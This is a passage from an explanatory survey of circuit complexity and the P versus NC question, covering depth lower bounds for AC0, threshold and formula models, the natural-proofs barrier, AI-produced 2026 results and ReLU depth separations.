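The copies multiply at each stage, so the new circuit can be exponentially large, while P = NC would require polynomial size. At exponential size, any function of n bits also has a much simpler circuit of depth about n + log n, which compares the input with every string on which the function is 1 and takes the OR of the results. Paterson and Valiant's method gives a shallower circuit only if s/log s is less than about n, which limits it to circuits with fewer than roughly n·log n gates. Dymond and Tompa proved a matching result, that alternating Turing machines, whose running time corresponds to circuit depth, can do t steps of ordinary computation in time t/log t. *Simulating Time With Square-Root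 Space* (Williams, 2025) lists as an open problem whether they can do it in time t^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0.

Another argument against P = NC is that every problem in P could then be solved with polylogarithmic memory, not counting the space that holds the input. Many theorists find this implausible. To evaluate a circuit of depth d, a program can start at the output and work backwards, evaluating one input of each gate and then the other. It only has to store a few bits for each gate on the current path, so the memory is proportional to d. For an input of a million bits and a circuit of depth (log n)², this is a small multiple of 400 bits. The method can be slow, because the program may evaluate the same gate repeatedly.

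A proof that P = NC would also settle whether P equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory. PSPACE contains P, and a theorem from 1965 shows that some PSPACE problems need more than polylogarithmic memory. Every problem in NC can be solved with polylogarithmic memory, so if P = NC, then P ≠ PSPACE. At least one of the statements P ≠ NC and P ≠ PSPACE is therefore true, but nobody has proved either.

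Williams's result weakened the intuition that long computations need a lot of memory. It showed that any computation a Turing machine with several tapes finishes in t steps can be done with memory proportional to √(t·log t). The previous bound, t/log t, had stood for 50 years. For t = 10^12, ignoring constant factors, the bound fell from 25 billion bits to about 6 million.

The proof divides the run into blocks of b steps. In b steps the machine can reach only about b cells of each tape, so the result of a block depends only on the block just before it and on the last blocks that used the same stretches of tape. Tracing these dependencies back from the final block gives a tree of height t/b in which each node has a value of about b bits. Evaluating the tree directly takes b bits for each level, or t bits in all. A 2024 algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz reuses the same b bits at every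 level and adds only about log b bits per level. The total is about b + (t/b)·log b, which is smallest when b is near √(t·log t).

Shalunov (2026) applied the same tree algorithm directly to circuits and showed that memory proportional to √(s·log s) is enough to evaluate a circuit with s gates. This improves the memory bound for circuit evaluation, which is P-complete. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (2026), Williams also announced extensions, with Danil Sibgatullin, to machines beyond those with several tapes.

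None of this brings P = NC much closer. The square root of a polynomial is still a polynomial, and the algorithm may take time exponential in b, so it does not give a fast parallel method. But it shows that a long-held belief can be wrong. According to Williams, researchers seem to have believed for decades that memory t^(1−ε) was impossible, and some proved theorems on that assumption. He adds that if he had found his reduction before Cook and Mertz found their algorithm, theorists would probably have taken it as a barrier to fast tree evaluation, since a better tree algorithm would have beaten a 50-year-old record. P-completeness is the same kind of argument against fast parallel algorithms, since such an algorithm for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P.

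In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a more prominent belief, the exponential-time hypothesis, on which theorists had based many hardness results since 1999. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be made true, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to n·log log n/√(log n), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. This reduces the exponent by only a slowly growing factor, whereas P = NC would mean that every polynomial-time problem could be solved in polylogarithmic depth. Still, decades without a better algorithm turned out to be weak evidence that none existed. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of the refutation.

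### Restricted models where the answer is known

Polynomial depth is provably stronger than polylogarithmic depth for circuits that use only AND and OR gates. These circuits are called monotone because changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. In 1997 Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie found a function that monotone circuits of polynomial size can compute, but only with depth at least n^ε, for some constant ε > 0. The function takes a list of rules of the form "from i and j, derive k" and outputs 1 if a target can be derived from a given starting point.

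Their proof builds on a game that Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson introduced in 1988. Alice holds an input on which the function is 1 and Bob holds one on which it is 0, and they must find a position where Alice has a 1 and Bob has a 0. They can do this by following a path through a monotone circuit for the function, starting at the output gate, where Alice's value is 1 and Bob's is 0. If the gate is an OR, at least one of its inputs is 1 for Alice and both are 0 for Bob, so Alice sends one bit to tell Bob which wire to follow. If it is an AND, Bob picks the wire. Each level takes one bit, and the path ends at a position that solves the game. Karchmer and Wigderson also proved the converse, so the least depth of a monotone circuit for the function equals the number of bits the players must exchange.

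Raz and McKenzie then arranged the rules in a pyramid, with each item derived from the two below it, and hid the status of each item in a table. Bob holds the table and Alice holds the position of the relevant entry, so they have to communicate to learn the status of any item. The hard part of the proof is to show that they can do no better than uncover items one at a time. In a pyramid of height h, they need to uncover about h items.

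Bipartite matching shows why this result cannot simply be carried over to ordinary circuits. Raz and Wigderson had already proved that monotone circuits for matching need depth proportional to the number of vertices, but polylogarithmic depth is enough for circuits with NOT gates.

Ketan Mulmuley proved a separation for a different model in 1999. His PRAMs can add, subtract, multiply and compare whole numbers of any length in one step, but they cannot read a number's individual binary digits. He proved that, for a large enough constant b, no such machine with 2^(√n/b) processors can solve minimum-cost flow, the version of the flow problem in which each pipe also has a price, in time √n/b on networks with n junctions. A similar bound holds for maximum flow. Both problems are in P, and his model covers nearly all known parallel algorithms for algebraic problems and network optimization.

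His argument lets the prices depend on a single number λ. For suitable networks, the graph of the lowest total cost against λ is a chain of straight segments with at least 2^(cn) corners, for some constant c > 0. After t steps of arithmetic, every number in the machine is a polynomial in λ of degree at most 2^t. By comparing such numbers, p processors can divide the possible inputs into at most 2^(t·(t + log p)) pieces over t steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If t and log p are both √n/b, this is about 2^(n/b²), which is too few pieces to account for all the corners.

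This argument depends on the ban on reading digits. The zigzag with 2^(k−1) peaks in the previous section also has exponentially many corners, yet a threshold circuit that receives x in binary can compute it in constant depth by deleting digits. Many corners are an obstacle for machines that only do arithmetic, but not always for machines that work on bits.

### Why VP ≠ VNP leaves the question open

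In 1983 Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff proved the theorem mentioned earlier in connection with the determinant. Under this theorem, polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply numbers can be converted to depth proportional to (log n)² if they compute polynomials of moderate degree. Extra depth therefore gives such circuits almost no advantage.

A simple case is the chain r₁ = a₁·r₀ + b₁, r₂ = a₂·r₁ + b₂, and so on. Although each step uses the previous result, two steps combine into r₂ = (a₂a₁)·r₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as one step, so the processors can merge 1,024 steps in 10 rounds without knowing r₀. The general proof uses the same idea for any circuit. If a gate computes a polynomial of degree d, an earlier gate whose polynomial has degree above d/2 can appear at most once in any product, because two copies would push the degree past d. The later gate's value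 is therefore a coefficient times the earlier gate's value, plus other terms. The new circuit computes these coefficients for all pairs of gates in parallel. Each round halves the degree of the remaining pieces, so there are about log d rounds, and each one takes depth proportional to log n to add its terms.

The limit on the degree is necessary. Squaring a variable k times takes k gates and gives degree 2^k. A circuit of depth D can only reach degree 2^D, so no circuit of depth less than k can compute the result. The limit is also why the method does not give P = NC. Any Boolean circuit can be written as an algebraic one, with AND as multiplication and XOR as addition modulo 2, but a circuit with m gates may then have degree up to 2^m. Since x² = x for bits, the function has an equivalent polynomial of degree at most n, the number of input bits, but nobody knows how to find a small circuit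 for that polynomial in general. The method gives depth about (log n)² only for Boolean circuits whose algebraic version has polynomial degree.

VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that have polynomial-size algebraic circuits, and by the 1983 theorem all of them also have shallow ones. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of a VP polynomial. Its hardest member is the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Anthropic's proof of November 2026 shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. Ignoring the constant, the bound is n³ when n is about 134 million, and the power of n increases as n grows. Aaronson reports that OpenAI published its own proof on the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

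A proof that P ≠ NC would need a problem that is easy for a sequential computer and hard for a parallel one. The permanent does not fit, because computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and it has no known polynomial-time algorithm. VP ≠ VNP also does not address depth, since depth makes no difference inside VP. Computational Complexity gives its Boolean counterpart, which would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² cannot solve such counting problems. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this, and even if it were proved, P could still equal NC, with the counting problems outside both.

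As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether P equals NC. Two of the year's results concern NC or classes inside it, and both remove randomness. One is the matching algorithm. The other, among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, proves that any yes/no problem solvable with random bits and logarithmic memory can also be solved in logarithmic memory without the random bits. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of those manuscripts brings P versus NP closer to a solution, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to that problem. P versus NC faces a similar obstacle, because a proof that the classes differ has to rule out every shallow circuit of polynomial size, including circuits that use NOT gates and work on individual bits.

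## Depth lower bounds proved for Boolean and threshold circuits

In the early 1980s Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, proved that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity. These circuits define AC0, the lowest class in the hierarchy, and parity is the standard function used to show their limits. Johan Håstad then proved that a depth-d circuit of this kind needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute parity on n inputs, for some constant c > 0. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for threshold circuits, and the known lower bounds on depth for general circuits of two-input gates are tiny.

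### Parity and the switching lemma

A depth-2 circuit for parity can be an OR of AND gates. (Depth and gate counts here exclude NOT gates on the inputs.) If an AND gate does not depend on one of the n bits, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the gate's output, so the circuit gives a wrong answer. Each AND gate must therefore depend on all n bits, which means it outputs 1 on only one string. The circuit needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2^(n−1) strings with an odd number of 1s, or 2^99 gates for 100 bits. An AND of ORs needs at least as many gates.

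A third layer reduces this to about 10,000 gates. The circuit divides the 100 bits into 10 blocks of 10. There are 512 ways to assign parities to the blocks so that the overall parity is 1. For each, an AND gate checks that every block has its assigned parity, using ORs of 10 bits, and a final OR gate combines the 512 results. There are 1,024 ORs of 10 bits per block, so the circuit has 10,240 + 512 + 1 = 10,753 gates. The same construction with more layers gives size about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) at depth d, so Håstad's bound for parity is tight except for the constant in the exponent.

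The lower bound comes from a random restriction, which sets most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. An OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, so a restriction fixes the output of most large gates. If each bit stays free with probability 1/10, the chance that an OR of 20 bits has no input set to 1 is 0.55^20, about 6 in a million. Parity does not get simpler, because whatever values the fixed bits take, the output is still the parity of the free bits or its opposite.

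Håstad's switching lemma makes this precise for two layers at a time. If each AND in an OR of ANDs has at most k inputs, and each bit is left free with probability p, then the result can be rewritten as an AND of ORs with at most s inputs each, except with probability at most (5pk)^s. For p = 1/(10k), this probability is at most 2^(−s).

The lemma removes one layer of a circuit per restriction:

1. A first restriction with p = 1/10 settles almost every bottom gate with more than s inputs. If s is a little larger than log₂ S, where S is the number of gates, some restriction works for all the gates at once.
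2. A second restriction, with p = 1/(10s), lets the two bottom layers switch from ORs of ANDs to ANDs of ORs. The layer above them also consists of ANDs, so the two AND layers merge and the depth falls by one.
3. After d − 2 rounds of switching, the circuit has depth 2, its bottom gates have at most s inputs, and about n/(10^(d−1)·s^(d−2)) bits are still free.

The remaining circuit computes the parity of the free bits, so its bottom gates must depend on all of them. This requires s to be at least about n^(1/(d−1))/10. Since s is close to log₂ S, the size S must be at least about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/10).

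The constant in the exponent makes a large difference at realistic sizes. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked PARITY lower bound for formulas, with every constant written out. For a million bits at depth 3, that bound is only 2^8 gates. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) gives the best bound for that depth as proportional to n^(1/4)·2^(√n), which is more than 2^1000 for a million bits.

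Depth-d circuits for parity need size roughly 2^(n^(1/(d−1))), so polynomial-size circuits for parity must have depth at least proportional to log n/log log n. This bound is tight because parity has polynomial-size circuits of that depth.

Håstad's argument starts at the inputs and works upwards. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (2026) proves the same bound by starting at the output gate and working down. A top-down argument keeps track of a set of odd strings and a set of even strings that the current gate must tell apart. If the output gate is an OR with few inputs, one of those inputs must be 1 on a sizable share of the odd strings and 0 on all the even ones, and the argument moves down to that input. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working on its own, found the first top-down proof that covers every depth, with n^(1/3^d) in the exponent. At depth 4 that is n^(1/81), against Håstad's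 n^(1/3). The paper's author then improved the argument and, with a combinatorial lemma that the model proved, reached Håstad's exponent.

### Each extra AC0 layer helps

Parity needs more than polynomial size at every constant depth, so it does not show that polynomial-size circuits can compute more at depth d + 1 than at depth d. Sipser introduced functions that alternate OR and AND to show this. Suppose a street has 10 buildings, each with 10 floors of 10 rooms, and one bit per room records whether its light is on. The function is 1 if some building has a lit room on every floor. A depth-3 circuit needs 100 ORs for the floors, 10 ANDs for the buildings and one final OR, or 111 gates. At depth 2, an AND of ORs needs 10^10 ORs, one for each way to pick a floor from every building. An OR of ANDs needs 10^11 ANDs.

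Sipser showed that for every d, some function has a small depth-d circuit but needs more than polynomial size at depth d − 1. Håstad proved an exponential bound using a variant of the switching lemma. Ordinary random restrictions would destroy Sipser's function along with the circuit, since almost every OR gate would soon have an input set to 1, which fixes its output. Håstad instead set the bits in groups, so that each round removes one layer from both the function and the circuit. Because the circuit starts with fewer layers, it runs out of them first.

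In 2017 Håstad, Benjamin Rossman, Rocco Servedio and Li-Yang Tan proved that depth-(d − 1) circuits of less than exponential size agree with a version of Sipser's function on barely more than half of all inputs.

### Functions harder than parity

For almost forty years nobody could prove a larger bound than parity's for any explicit function at any depth of 3 or more. Lecomte and Ramakrishnan showed in 2026 that every function that depends only on the number of 1s in its input has circuits of about the same size as parity's, so none of these functions could give a larger bound. In October 2026 OpenAI published a function in P whose depth-3 circuits need more than 2^(A√n) gates for every constant A, once n is large enough. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) explains that the gain over √n in the exponent grows extremely slowly.

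*Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) proves a size lower bound of 2^(c·(n log n)^(1/(d−1))) for every fixed depth d ≥ 3. At depth 3 with a million bits, ignoring constants, this raises the exponent from 1,000 to about 4,500. One of the paper's hard functions treats the n bits as an element of a finite field with 2^n elements, takes its reciprocal and reduces the result to a single bit. Flattening every piece of the circuit with the switching lemma can leave only about 1/(10s) of the bits free. Li and Zhong leave about log n times as many free and let small depth-2 pieces remain. They show that the function agrees with any such piece on barely more than half the inputs. Parity doesn't have this property, which is consistent with its smaller circuits.

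In 1977 Leslie Valiant showed that any circuit of two-input gates with linear size and logarithmic depth can be converted to a depth-3 AC0 circuit of size 2^(c·n/log log n), for a constant c. The conversion cuts a few wires so that each remaining piece depends on few inputs, then tries every combination of values on the cut wires, much as the parity circuit does for its blocks. A large enough depth-3 lower bound for a function would therefore show that the function has no linear-size circuit of logarithmic depth. Ignoring constants, the exponent for a million bits would have to exceed roughly 230,000, and the exponent in Li and Zhong's bound is about 4,500.

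### Threshold gates resist restrictions

Random restrictions barely affect a majority gate. If a restriction fixes 9,900 of its 10,000 inputs at random, the number of 1s among them is within 50 of its average about two times in three. The other 100 inputs can add anything from 0 to 100, so in those cases they still determine the majority. Parity is also not hard for threshold circuits, since a depth-2 circuit computes the parity of n bits with n + 1 gates.

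In 1987, András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues separated depth 3 from depth 2 for threshold circuits with weights at most polynomial in n. They used the inner product modulo 2, which takes two n-bit strings and outputs the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. Feeding the outputs of n AND gates into the depth-2 parity circuit computes this function at depth 3 with 2n + 1 gates.

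The depth-2 lower bound starts with the output gate, which takes a weighted sum of the gates below it. This sum is at least 1 higher on inputs where the function is 1 than on inputs where it is 0. If the absolute values of the weights add up to T, then for some lower gate, the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1 must differ between the two groups by at least 1/T.

A single gate with small weights is too weak for that. The inputs form a table with a row for each first string and a column for each second string. The gate gives the same outputs on any two rows whose first strings have the same weighted sum. If weights are at most W, the rows fall into at most nW + 1 groups, and within each group the gate outputs 1 on a rectangle, a set of columns across all the group's rows. By a classical lemma, the numbers of 1s and 0s of the inner product on any rectangle differ by at most 2^(−n/2) times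 the size of the whole table. For n = 100 and weights up to 100, the gate's advantage is at most about 2·10,001/2^50, or 2 in 100 billion. T must then be at least 56 billion, so a depth-2 circuit needs more than 500 million gates, compared with 201 at depth 3.

With arbitrary weights, every row can have a different sum, and the argument gives no bound. Jürgen Forster later found a method that handles large weights at the output gate, so the unsolved case is large weights in the first layer. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, from November 2026, still lists a superpolynomial bound for depth-2 threshold circuits as a major open problem. Safran notes that separating any larger constant depth from depth 3 is also open.

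The best bounds for arbitrary weights are polynomial. In 2016 Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved that depth-2 threshold circuits need about n^(3/2)/(log n)³ gates, and n^(5/2)/(log n)^(7/2) wires, to compute a function defined by Alexander Andreev. Half of the function's input is a table of n/2 bits, and the other half is arranged in about log n rows. The parities of these rows together give a position in the table, and the function outputs the bit stored there.

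The gate bound follows from a more drastic restriction, which fixes the table and all but one bit in each row, leaving about log n bits free. Each threshold gate then remains undecided with probability about (log n)/√n. The undecided gates must still compute the function of log n bits that the table describes. A circuit with t gates can be described in about t·(log n)² bits, and some tables have no description much shorter than n/2 bits, so t must be at least about n/(log n)². Dividing by the probability that a gate remains undecided gives the bound of n^(3/2)/(log n)³ gates.

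Later work raised both exponents. Lijie Chen, Avishay Tal and Yichuan Wang proved gate bounds of n^(5/2−δ) for every δ > 0. Nag (2026) proved a wire bound of about n³/(log n)^12 in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR*, and it holds even for circuits that are right on only slightly more than half of inputs. If the circuit must be right on a fixed share of inputs above half, the divisor falls to (log n)^9, but even then the bound exceeds Kane and Williams's only when n is above about 10^20, ignoring constants. Nag's hard function is also much less explicit than Andreev's. It is in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time given answers to questions in NP, whereas Andreev's function can be computed in linear time.

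Nag's proof uses a method that Williams developed, in which a fast algorithm for analysing circuits implies a limit on what they can compute. If small circuits of some type could solve every problem in a large class, a machine that is allowed to guess could guess a small circuit that encodes its own long computation, instead of writing the computation out. An algorithm that checks such a circuit faster than trying all 2^n inputs would then let the machine finish so quickly that it would contradict the theorem that machines can solve more problems when given more time. Nag supplies the algorithm, which estimates the share of inputs that a depth-2 circuit accepts.

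### TC0, NC1 and permutations of five objects

Separating TC0 from NC1 would show that some problem in NC1 has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of any constant depth. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* gives composition in certain groups as a candidate for such a problem. The best-known case is composing a list of n permutations of five objects. This problem is in NC1 because neighbouring permutations can be merged in pairs, as in the automaton example. David Barrington showed in 1986 that it is NC1-complete, so every problem in NC1 reduces to it by a very simple translation.

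Barrington's proof represents logic gates with permutations. The notation (1 2 3 4 5) means the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on, with 5 sent back to 1. Suppose a list of permutations P composes to (1 2 3 4 5) if bit x is 1 and moves nothing if x is 0, and a list Q does the same for bit y with (1 3 5 4 2). Suppose we then apply P, Q, the reverse of P, and the reverse of Q, in that order. If x is 0, P and its reverse do nothing, and Q and its reverse cancel. If y is 0, Q and its reverse do nothing, and P and its reverse cancel. If both bits are 1, the result is (1 3 2 5 4), which is also a single cycle through all five objects.

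Four lists therefore combine into one list for x AND y. NOT adds no length because it only requires adjusting the last permutation. A circuit of depth D becomes a list of at most 4^D permutations, about a million for depth 10, so the length is polynomial in n when D is proportional to log n. Four objects are not enough, because repeating the trick at most three times on their permutations always gives the permutation that moves nothing. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compose permutations of four objects.

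TC0 therefore differs from NC1 exactly when constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits cannot compose a sequence of permutations of five objects. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that a lower bound on wires barely above linear would be enough to prove this. It would suffice to show that, for every constant c > 1, threshold circuits of large depth d need more than n^(1+c^(−d)) wires for this task.

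The argument supposes that a depth-5 threshold circuit with n² wires could compose n permutations. One can then cut a list of 2^21 permutations, about 2 million, into blocks of 8 and compose each block with a small copy of the circuit. The 2^18 copies have 64 wires each, or 2^24 in total, and leave 2^18 permutations. Blocks of 64 reduce these to 2^12, again with 2^24 wires, and one last copy with 2^24 wires composes the rest. The total is about 50 million wires at depth 15, whereas a single depth-5 circuit for the whole list would need about 4 trillion. In general, three stages take about n^(8/7) wires, and each further stage roughly halves the excess over 1 in the exponent.

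Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that threshold circuits of depth d need about n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The same bound holds for composing a list of n permutations, because a string of bits can be turned into a list in which each 1 swaps two objects and each 0 does nothing.

| Depth | Wires if the depth-5 circuit existed | Wires known to be necessary |
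|---|---|---|
| 5 | n² | n^1.012 |
| 10 | n^1.333 | n^1.00015 |
| 15 | n^1.143 | n^1.000002 |

A lower bound above the middle column in any one row would rule out the depth-5 circuit with n² wires. Proving TC0 ≠ NC1 means ruling out every fixed depth and power of n in this way, so c must come arbitrarily close to 1. Parity can't be used for this, because applying the same stages to its depth-2 circuit, which has about n² wires, shows that parity's lower bound cannot hold for any c below √2 (about 1.41).

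### The natural-proofs barrier

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that most known lower-bound methods cannot work against circuits strong enough to do cryptography. A typical proof picks a property that the hard function has and no function with small circuits has. For parity, the property can be that the function never becomes constant when all but some small power of n of its n input bits are fixed. Small AC0 circuits lack this property because fixing a suitable choice of that many bits makes them constant.

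Two more features make this proof "natural". Almost all Boolean functions have the property, and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the length of the function's truth table, the list of all 2^n outputs. The program can try every way to fix some of the bits, because there are only 3^n of them, which is less than the square of 2^n.

A test like this would break pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random functions without it. If small circuits of some class can compute such functions, a natural proof against that class would distinguish them from random functions, because random functions almost always pass its test and functions from the class always fail. Reading a whole truth table takes about 2^n steps, but a key of length polynomial in n can be long enough to withstand attacks that run that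 long.

Safran notes that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 4 can already compute candidate pseudorandom functions. A design by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold shows why shallow threshold circuits can do this. The input bits select numbers from the key, and the circuit multiplies them. It then raises a fixed number to the resulting power, which also reduces to multiplying many numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can perform such multiplications. A natural proof therefore cannot give superpolynomial bounds at depth 4 or above unless these candidates are insecure. As far as anyone knows, this barrier does not apply at depths 2 and 3, so the lack of bounds there has some other cause.

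The barrier does not rule out proofs that concern unusual functions. Chen and Tell's argument needs a problem that can be cut into blocks and reassembled, and almost no function has this structure. Williams's method derives its hard function by contradiction from a theorem about running times, rather than from a property of most functions. According to Aaronson, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP for algebraic circuits end with a similar construction, diagonalization, which builds a function that differs from every small circuit, and this should let them avoid the barrier. Krishnan and Mossel avoid it in another way. Their lower bound concerns exact real outputs, so it does not use a property of a Boolean truth table, but it also gives no bound for Boolean functions.

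### Depth records for circuits of two-input gates

P versus NC is about circuits of two-input gates, and the known lower bounds on their depth come from lower bounds on formula size. A depth-D circuit unfolds into a formula with at most 2^D leaves, which are occurrences of input bits, so a function whose formulas need L leaves needs depth at least log₂ L. The best lower bound for an explicit function is about n³ leaves, which Håstad proved in 1998 and Tal sharpened in 2014. This gives a depth of about 3·log₂ n, or 60 for a million bits, compared with the trivial bound of 20 for any function that depends on all its bits.

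The cubic bound is also for Andreev's function. If a random restriction leaves a fraction p of the bits free, a formula of AND, OR and NOT gates shrinks to about p² times its original size. With one free bit in each row, p is about (log n)/n, and the remaining formula must still compute an arbitrary function of log n bits, which can take almost n leaves. The original formula must therefore have had at least about n³ leaves, up to factors of log n. If XOR gates are also allowed, the best known lower bound is about n² leaves, or depth 2·log₂ n.

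AI-generated results in 2026 have not changed this record. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science as of October, lists the depth-3 bound but nothing on formula size or TC0 versus NC1. In November, *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) still gave about n³ as the best lower bound on formula size. Proving P ≠ NC would require replacing the 3·log₂ n depth bound with one that outgrows every power of log n, at least for circuits of polynomial size.

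In 1995 Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson proposed a way to prove depth lower bounds above 3·log₂ n. The composition of a function f of m bits with a function g of k bits takes m·k bits arranged in m rows, applies g to each row, and applies f to the m results. The obvious circuit for it has the depth of f plus the depth of g, and they conjectured that no circuit is much shallower.

Repeating the construction would produce a hard function. Most functions of 16 bits need depth close to 16. Stacking one of them four levels high gives a function of 16⁴ = 65,536 bits, which under the conjecture needs depth close to 64. The truth table of the 16-bit function has another 65,536 bits and can be part of the input, so the combined function is in P. The total input length is 2^17, where the current record lower bound on depth is only about 51. With log n in place of 16, the conjectured depth grows to about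 (log n)²/log log n, which would prove that P is not contained in NC1.

It would not prove P ≠ NC, however, because the hard function lies in NC. A circuit can look up the table once per level and compute the whole stack in depth (log n)²/log log n, up to a constant factor.

The game between Alice and Bob from the previous section shows why the conjecture is hard to prove. In the version for general circuits, f is 0 on Alice's string and 1 on Bob's, and they look for any position where the strings differ. The number of bits they must exchange again equals the depth. For a stacked function, the obvious strategy is to find a row where g gives different results for the two strings, then play the game for g on that row. But the players might exchange fewer bits by working on whichever row turns out to be convenient.

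Chukhin and colleagues show that a free choice among k different instances of a game saves at most on the order of log k + log n bits. Under the previous bound, if one instance took 10,000 bits, a choice might have cut that to about 100, ignoring constants. The new bound removes one way the conjecture could fail. The paper also refutes the general form of a further conjecture that Irit Dinur and Or Meir had proposed as a step towards proving the first.

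### A superlinear size bound for element distinctness

In November 2026 OpenAI proved the first superlinear lower bound on the size of circuits of two-input gates for an explicit problem in P, element distinctness, which is the problem of deciding whether all the items on a list are different. Until then the best known lower bounds were small multiples of n. Li and Yang proved 3.1n in 2022, and Li and Zhong cite a 2026 preprint with 3.5n.

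OpenAI published the bound as a step in a paper proving that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, but the paper did not mention the bound's implications for circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, summarises a New Scientist report of 4 December that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams noticed these implications. Zamir called the paper long and poorly written, and said that researchers do not yet understand how the model found the bound.

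Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives the exact form of the lower bound for element distinctness. The list has 2^w words of 2w bits each, so n = 2w·2^w. For some constant η > 0 and all large enough w, every circuit for the problem needs more than (n·w^η − 3n)/4 gates. Since w is close to log₂ n, this is proportional to n(log n)^η. The proof shows that η exists without giving its value. η is at most 1, because a circuit can sort the words and compare neighbours using a number of gates proportional to n log n.

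OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a different kind of network. Go Check Yourself added a computer-checked translation from Boolean circuits, which turns a circuit with s gates into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. The bound holds for circuits of any depth, including logarithmic depth, so it also achieves what Valiant had hoped to achieve through depth-3 circuits.

The bound implies almost nothing about depth, because element distinctness is easy to parallelize. For w = 20, the list has about a million words of 40 bits, and a circuit can compare all 550 billion pairs at once. One layer of XOR gates finds the positions where two words differ, 6 layers of ORs combine the 40 results for each pair, and 39 layers of ANDs check that every pair differs. The total depth is 46 on an input of 42 million bits. With gates that take any number of inputs, the depth is constant, so element distinctness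 is in AC0, even though circuits of two-input gates need more than linear size to compute it.

In a circuit of two-input gates with depth D, at most 2^D − 1 gates can affect the output, so a size lower bound of S gives a depth lower bound of about log₂ S. For a size bound of n(log n)^η, the depth bound is about log₂ n + η·log₂ log₂ n. With w = 20, the largest conceivable η raises the depth bound from about 25 to about 30.

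Stronger size bounds would have the same limit. Every problem in P has circuits of size at most n^k for some constant k, so a lower bound on size can imply a depth bound of at most k·log₂ n. This is far short of what P ≠ NC requires.

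## Functions of real inputs that deep networks compute and shallow ones cannot

Theorists have proved exponential gaps between every two neighbouring depths for ReLU networks that read real numbers, but nobody has done so for threshold circuits. Real inputs make such gaps easier to prove because a single real number can carry unlimited detail, which a shallow network has trouble resolving. Most of the proofs rely on an exponentially steep function, inputs exponentially far from the origin, or a limit on the shallow network's weights.

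### Folding an interval

On the interval from 0 to 1, two ReLU neurons can compute the tent map t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The graph of t(t(x)) is therefore two half-width tents side by side. Each further application of t adds one hidden layer and doubles the number of tents, so after k applications the graph has 2^k straight pieces.

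Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, counted the straight pieces in a network's output to show that shallow networks cannot compute some functions that deep networks of similar size can. The output of a ReLU network with a single input consists entirely of such pieces. Suppose the input range splits into intervals, and on each of them the output of every neuron in some hidden layer is a straight line. Within one interval, a neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of these lines. This sum is also a straight line and crosses zero at most once, so the neuron adds at most one bend. A layer of m neurons therefore splits each interval into at most m + 1 parts, and a network with h hidden layers of m neurons has at most (m + 1)^h pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

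With 20 applications of the tent map, the zigzag has 2^20 = 1,048,576 pieces.

| Hidden layers | Fewest neurons that could produce 2^20 pieces | Neurons known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 2,046 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 124 | 128 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |

The last column comes from dividing the 20 applications among the layers. With two hidden layers, each layer computes the zigzag produced by 10 applications, which takes 1,024 neurons. Adding the second hidden layer reduces the total number of neurons by a factor of 512, by far the largest reduction, while going from 10 hidden layers to 20 gives no reduction with this construction. In general, h hidden layers need about h·2^(k/h) neurons, so the gap is exponential only when h is much smaller than k.

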